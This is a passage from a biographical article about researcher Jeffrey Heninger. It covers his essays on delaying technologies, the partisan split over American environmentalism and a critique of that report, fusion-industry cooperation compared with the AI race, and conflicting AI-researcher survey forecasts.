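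- Governments may want AI too much to restrain it, since it pays off faster than nuclear power. In what appears to be his reply, Heninger answered that few policymakers expected AI to transform economic growth, and that a British strategy document mentioned AI 15 times but "cyber" 45 times and "nuclear" 43 times. Word counts are thin evidence, and these describe the politics of 2023.

Most of his examples cover about 50 years, so they provide little evidence about whether a ban could last for a thousand. He thought an institution could last that long only if it persuaded each new generation that it was worth keeping, and that a police state had no obvious advantage in doing so.

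In March 2024, Heninger considered the timing of New York's subway in *Was a Subway in New York City Inevitable?* London opened its first underground line in 1863, and trains still use a Baltimore railway tunnel from 1873. Steam engines made ventilating the early tunnels difficult but not impossible. New York had no subway until 1904, so having the technology and an obvious use for it did not determine when the city would build one. Because New York did eventually build a subway, this is better evidence that a society can delay a useful technology than that it can give one up.

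### How environmentalism became partisan

In his 2024 report *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, Heninger applied the same question about inevitability to a political movement. He thinks that concern for the environment is not naturally left-wing and that American parties were not bound to divide over it. He gave the polling evidence in AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* (2024).

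The parties are more divided on the environment than on almost any other issue. In a 2023 Gallup poll on 24 issues, whether to put the environment ahead of energy development tied with government healthcare for the widest gap between them. In a Pew poll that year on which of 21 policies should be a top priority, the gap was 47 percentage points on protecting the environment and 46 on climate change, about ten points more than on anything else.

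The American gap was also almost twice as large as any other in a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies. Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had no significant gap. General hostility between parties does not explain the difference, because France and South Korea have about as much hostility as the United States. Heninger compared 14 countries and found no correlation between the strength of party conflict and the left–right gap in people's willingness to change how they live and work for the climate.

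The partisan division is fairly new. In the 1970s, Democrats were about ten points more likely than Republicans to say that the government spent too little on the environment. Republican support then rose faster, and by 1990 over 70% of both parties wanted more spending. Over the next two decades, Democratic support stayed roughly level while Republican support fell sharply. On similar questions, Gallup found a gap of 15 points in 1997 and more than 50 in 2021.

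Heninger concludes that ideology alone cannot be the cause. Ronald Reagan had already committed the Republicans to small government in the 1980s, yet he praised the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty to protect the ozone layer, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. So Heninger looks instead at decisions by particular people.

His account begins with Al Gore, who led hearings as a Democratic congressman in the 1980s against Reagan's cuts to climate research. Environmentalists and climate scientists formed alliances with Democrats like him. According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, Heninger's summary of the argument, they did not seek similar alliances with Republicans, who were still receptive. In 1992, the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation that had mostly stayed out of party politics, endorsed Bill Clinton and his running mate, Gore.

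The Clinton administration then pursued two flawed policies. The first, an energy tax proposed in 1993, applied to energy rather than carbon dioxide, so it included nuclear and hydroelectric power. The administration exempted particular industries, which weakened the tax without making it more popular, and then abandoned it. Members of Congress who had supported it did badly in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. The second policy was the Kyoto Protocol, which restricted rich countries but not developing ones. The Senate had voted unanimously in 1997 against any climate treaty that did this, but Clinton signed the protocol anyway and never submitted it to the Senate. Surveys before and after the public debate showed that overall opinion had not changed, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's policy and strong Republicans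 away from it.

This gave fossil fuel companies an opportunity. In 1989, they and some manufacturers had formed the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions. Conservative think tanks took money from the industry and published doubts about climate science. The first major one started doing this in 1991, but most had no public position until about 1996. Heninger is unsure whether the think tanks led Republican politicians or followed them. The gap kept growing even after the coalition disbanded in 2001.

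Heninger also asked whether partisanship had helped the movement, and concluded that it had not. Overall support for environmental spending fell as the partisan gap opened, and Gallup's measures of opinion on global warming were roughly flat from 2001 to 2021. Congress passed clearly more major environmental laws from the 1960s to the 1980s than it did later. Presidents also began to reverse one another's policies. Barack Obama negotiated the Paris climate agreement, Donald Trump withdrew from it and Joe Biden rejoined it. These reversals are the clearest harm from partisanship. The fall in legislation could have other causes, such as Congress finding it harder to pass any laws.

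### The case for rejection

A LessWrong user wrote a mock conference review, *A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, and would have recommended rejecting the report. The reviewer thought Heninger had documented the split well and was somewhat convinced that Clinton and Gore were partly to blame. The main complaint was that the evidence did not support Heninger's claims about causes.

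The reviewer objected that the report contains little about what the environmental movement itself did, unless Clinton and Gore count as part of it, and found no support for the claim that environmentalists "focused exclusively on one side of the aisle". This objection is mostly right. The Sierra Club's endorsement is an example of partisan focus, but it does not show that the movement as a whole neglected Republicans.

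The reviewer also found very little evidence that Republicans and conservative think tanks were still receptive in the early 1990s. Heninger's evidence is that the Senate approved the United Nations climate convention in 1992 so easily that it did not record individual votes, and that most of the think tanks had not yet taken a side. But the convention left limits on emissions to later negotiations, and a think tank with no position is not necessarily open to persuasion.

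A related complaint was that Heninger never explains what environmentalists should have done differently, since they could not have created a Republican Al Gore. They did have possible Republican allies, such as Newt Gingrich, who led the party to victory in 1994 and had once belonged to the Sierra Club, and Senator John McCain, who later co-sponsored a bill to cap emissions. But evidence is lacking that courting such people would have changed their party's course.

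The reviewer's best point is a rival explanation. Environmentalists and fossil fuel companies may have had incompatible interests, and each was powerful enough to win over a major party. The conflict would then have intensified in the 1990s because politicians first proposed policies that seriously threatened the companies' profits in that decade. Heninger's comparison with other countries doesn't rule this out, because Britain is the only useful counterexample. Apart from Britain, the seven places without a partisan gap produce little oil or gas, so they had no comparable industry to fight.

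Some smaller objections are also valid. Heninger attributes the split partly to environmental groups taking on unrelated causes, but he acknowledges in his report that it is unclear how far they had done so when the split began. He also leaves out the wider Republican distrust of science and academia. The reviewer suggested that the energy tax and Kyoto might have been reasonable gambles that failed. That is possible, but they could still have caused the split.

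The report is good evidence that environmentalism does not have to divide a country by party, but much weaker evidence that American environmentalists could have prevented the division.

Heninger advised other movements to try not to become as partisan as environmentalism. According to Pulse Augur's *AI activists advised to learn from environmentalism's partisan pitfalls*, a machine-written summary, they should keep allies in both parties and not give up on one side when a split begins. Partisanship does enough harm that this is worth trying, even if it might not have worked for the environmentalists.

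His posts on the polling and on the effects of partisanship do not mention AI, and their advice is for movements in general. But the posts complicate his earlier optimism about regulating AI, which he had based partly on surveys showing public support, because environmentalists had large majorities in both parties in 1990 and soon lost their majority in one. About two years after the posts appeared, a forum editor who recirculated one of them thought that AI had not yet become partisan in the same way, because both parties still included opponents of data centres, technology enthusiasts and people worried about extinction.

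## What has he done since AI Impacts?

Heninger probably left AI Impacts between July 2024 and February 2025, but no known source gives that date or the date he joined MATS. He last posted on the AI Impacts blog in July 2024, when he summarized two academic papers, one on how admitting uncertainty affects public trust and one on the growth of European cities before the Industrial Revolution. He posted his next three essays directly to LessWrong, but this is weak evidence that he had left, because he had sometimes done the same while at AI Impacts. In one of the two essays he posted on 7 February 2025, however, he wrote about working there in the past tense. By June 2026, he was a Senior Research Manager at MATS, according to his staff profile, *Jeffrey Heninger*. MATS still listed him on its staff page in November.

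### Managing research at MATS

MATS runs its fellowship in Berkeley and London, with mentors in alignment, governance, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI systems). It takes about 300 fellows a year, according to its job advertisement for a *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*. The main programme lasts about three months, and some fellows stay for another six to twelve. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor.

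Research managers handle much of what that hour leaves out. They track each fellow's progress, help when a project gets stuck, and advise on careers and working relationships. A senior research manager mostly manages other research managers. MATS's *Senior Research Manager*, an advertisement updated in December 2025, describes someone who starts with a team of three or four managers, meets each of them weekly, and makes sure their fellows reach the programme's milestones. Such a team supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows. Some senior managers also coach fellows directly, but it is unclear whether Heninger does. His profile names no fellows or projects, so there is no basis for crediting him with any particular MATS research.

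### CFS and OpenAI

*Racing Towards Fusion and AI*, one of the February 2025 essays, develops a comparison between Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) and OpenAI that Heninger first made in a January 2024 post for AI Impacts. In that post, he wrote that OpenAI had 770 employees, while CFS had more than 600, plus over 100 contractors. OpenAI had raised about five times as much money, but most of it came from a single $10 billion investment by Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI was also two to three years older, and at CFS's age it had raised less than CFS. Heninger wasn't sure what to conclude, but he thought the figures were some evidence that investors did not value AI and fusion very differently, and that people may overrate whichever industry dominates their own city or social circle.

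A reader pointed out that he had left out the companies' valuations, which measure investors' opinions more directly. OpenAI had recently raised money at a $100 billion valuation. A 2021 estimate for CFS was between $7 billion and $11 billion.

CFS has grown since then. By the summer of 2026 it had raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the money ever invested in fusion companies, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*. It also had more than 1,000 staff, according to Shankland (2026), *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, on the company's blog. CFS is now about as old as OpenAI was in early 2024. The two companies still have broadly similar staff numbers at the same age, but Microsoft's 2023 investment in OpenAI alone was two and a half times everything CFS has raised, so Heninger's adjustment for age no longer closes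 the funding gap.

### Why fusion companies cooperate

In the 2025 essay, Heninger lists other similarities between the industries. Each has about ten major players, including companies and governments. In each, it costs about a billion dollars to make something impressive, and success could have a large effect on the world economy. He argues that if incentives alone made companies race, fusion companies should be racing too. In his experience, they are not. They want to sell electricity as soon as possible but would be happy to see anyone succeed.

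He traces this attitude to 1969. Soviet scientists had reported surprisingly good results from T-3, a tokamak in Moscow, and their leader, Lev Artsimovich, invited a British team to measure the temperature themselves. Fusion researchers kept collaborating across the Iron Curtain for the rest of the Cold War. Planning for ITER began in the 1980s, when tensions were high, and its members now include the United States, Russia and China.

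Heninger's argument about private companies mainly concerns the dozen or so, including CFS, that he calls "academic". Their founders came from university or national laboratory research, they use designs that physicists have studied for decades, and they publish their results. His best evidence is that CFS has made its high-temperature superconducting tape available to competitors. The first experiment to use it belonged to the University of Wisconsin and its spin-off Realta Fusion. Heninger also repeats an unconfirmed rumour that CFS sells the tape at or below cost in return for shares in other start-ups. At a conference, he asked someone from CFS what the company would do if a rival design worked better than its own, and was told, "We'd probably buy them."

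Later events suggest that CFS has business reasons for being helpful. In April 2026 it agreed to build magnets for Realta's next machine, a commercial-scale successor and Realta's first power plants. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *CFS–Realta magnet partnership speeds fusion energy progress* describes the deal as giving fusion more chances to succeed, and as potentially worth billions of dollars to CFS. CFS also does not have sole control of the tape. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced in September that it had placed a large order for tape with Fujikura, a Japanese manufacturer. If other start-ups can buy from such manufacturers too, CFS is giving up less of an advantage than Heninger suggests.

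The rest of his evidence is mostly personal and comes, he says, from knowing people in the field. He also cites some friendly remarks about cooperation from a 2022 industry panel, though such remarks are expected in that setting.

Helion, another leading fusion company, is a partial exception. Its founders worked on plasma engines for spacecraft, its design is less well studied, and it has published less about its two latest experiments. One of its press releases quotes an investor on "leading the race". Heninger thinks it would be unfair to call Helion a defector, because it is older than the academic companies and has always followed different norms. Its approach has not stopped the others from cooperating, and he doubted that even an early success for Helion would. He expected the academic companies to attract more talent over the long run and, less confidently, more capital. According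 to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, Helion raised $465 million in the year to July 2026, while CFS raised $863 million and Proxima Fusion, another company on Heninger's list, raised $518 million. These figures fit his expectation about capital, but his forecast was about who would be producing more electricity in 50 years.

He was less sure about China. Its scientists collaborate widely with foreign laboratories, but he did not know whether they also work with Western start-ups.

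### Is racing a choice?

Heninger concludes that an industry races because its members collectively choose to. Leaders' decisions at important moments, such as Artsimovich's in 1969, create expectations about how people in the field behave. Someone who breaks them loses respect and then has more trouble finding good employees and collaborators. The AI industry has the opposite expectations, so the same pressures encourage competition. Heninger thinks such a culture can be stronger than formal rules, and cites the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI as an example. Changing it would mean persuading many people. He also admits that cooperation may have reduced funding, since governments spend more freely when they think they are racing a rival.

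Most of the critics on LessWrong thought the incentives were less alike than he claimed. Heninger grants that AI companies expect a larger reward, and says this might help explain "why fusion attracts idealists and AI attracts megalomaniacs". But he regards both expected futures as stories people have created, not established facts. A reader of his 2024 post had tried to quantify the difference. The world spends about $1.8 trillion a year on generating electricity, so even free fusion power would save no more than that, leaving aside the benefit to the climate. AI could affect a large part of a world economy of about $96.5 trillion.

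One critic argued that fusion would mostly replace other sources of energy, whereas AI could change almost every kind of work. AI might also improve itself, and the first company to reach a certain level could then leave the others permanently behind. Heninger answered that the Industrial Revolution also changed nearly everything and centred on energy, so very cheap fusion might do the same. Fusion researchers could talk about how industrial power helped Britain dominate the world for two centuries, but they feel they shouldn't hype their work that much. He added that nobody knew whether runaway self-improvement would happen, and that even if it did, the race would be very different if the leading companies credibly promised to help the others catch up.

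Another reader replied that AI companies could not credibly commit even to their own stated policies, and that AI might be winner-take-all without any runaway self-improvement. Software companies such as Google and Meta became almost impossible to catch once they had captured a market, while a fusion company loses little if a rival opens a power plant five years earlier. This is a serious problem for Heninger's argument, because it gives AI companies an ordinary commercial reason to race that fusion companies don't have. The self-improvement argument has also become less speculative, as AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research. The history of fusion still shows that a valuable technology does not always produce a race, but it is weak evidence that AI companies could have avoided one.

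Another objection is that AI researchers used to cooperate too. Google, for example, published the design of the transformer, the basis of modern language models. One critic argued that this changed when OpenAI's GPT-3 convinced people that the technology worked, and that fusion has not yet had its "GPT-3 moment". Heninger predicted that fusion's culture of cooperation would survive such a moment. He expects that after SPARC passes a Q of 5, CFS will still be supplying tape, or planning to supply it, to at least three other fusion start-ups. The critic thought the real breakthrough would be a net energy gain for the whole plant, perhaps at a Q of about 10. Heninger made the same prediction for a Q above 10, and for when CFS first sells electricity to the grid.

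Nobody can check this prediction yet. In July 2026 CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, described SPARC as about 80% built and expected construction to finish in early to mid 2027, according to Fusion Energy Base. The outcome may be weak evidence about CFS's culture, because any company that earns billions from selling magnets to its rivals would want to keep supplying them. The prediction's wording is also a problem, because it refers to tape, while the deal with Realta is for complete magnets.

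Another reader questioned the comparison, noting that Heninger had met the fusion people but perhaps knew AI companies mainly through the news. The reader suggested that AI researchers may also privately see one another as allies, since specialists can change employers more easily than fields. This is a reasonable doubt about how much the two communities differ, because Heninger had written that he did not have as good a feel for the AI community. But it does not explain why the AI companies' leaders talk openly about beating their competitors.

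### Every task and every occupation

The other essay of 7 February 2025 is about a puzzle in AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys included questions about two milestones that sound almost the same. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

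An occupation is arguably just a complicated task, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. High-level machine intelligence should therefore come at the same time as full automation or later. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent to one question or the other, and the results came out the other way round. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of each:

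| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap was much smaller for the early part of the forecasts. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037.

Heninger considered several explanations, but none fully satisfied him. Researchers' forecasts are not very consistent in general. They gave dates about 20 years later when they were given years and asked for probabilities than when they were given probabilities and asked for years. But that difference is far smaller than the gap in the table. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. That would matter if respondents expected a catastrophe, though Heninger doubted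 that most of them read the wording so closely. They might also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined how long employers would take to replace people.

His best guess was that people had different ideas of what a "task" is. They may have thought only of mental work, or only of narrow, well-defined problems and not the vaguer responsibilities of a job. The examples in the survey could have encouraged this. Before the main question, one group considered four tasks from a list of 39, and the other considered four occupations. Respondents expected two of the occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, to take longer to automate than any task on the list. Heninger suggested using the anonymised answers, which are public, to check whether people who happened to see harder tasks also gave later dates for "every task".

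Most reports on the surveys mention only the earlier dates. Heninger thought "every task" sounded closer to the usual definitions of AGI. But if respondents had only narrow tasks in mind, an AI that met their standard might still be unable to do an AI researcher's job, and "every occupation" would be the better guide. He was comfortable treating 2116 as "maybe never", because the survey was not designed to measure forecasts beyond 2100. The gap left him unsure whether the typical AI researcher expected AGI in the foreseeable future.

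The latest answers he had were from 2023, and he mentioned that a fourth AI Impacts survey was under way. A newer survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, makes "maybe never" less plausible. In 2026, the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, with 2050 as the median date. Its definition refers to both occupations and tasks but excludes physical work, which removes one of the ambiguities that worried Heninger but also makes the milestone easier to reach than full automation of labor, so the two dates are not directly comparable.
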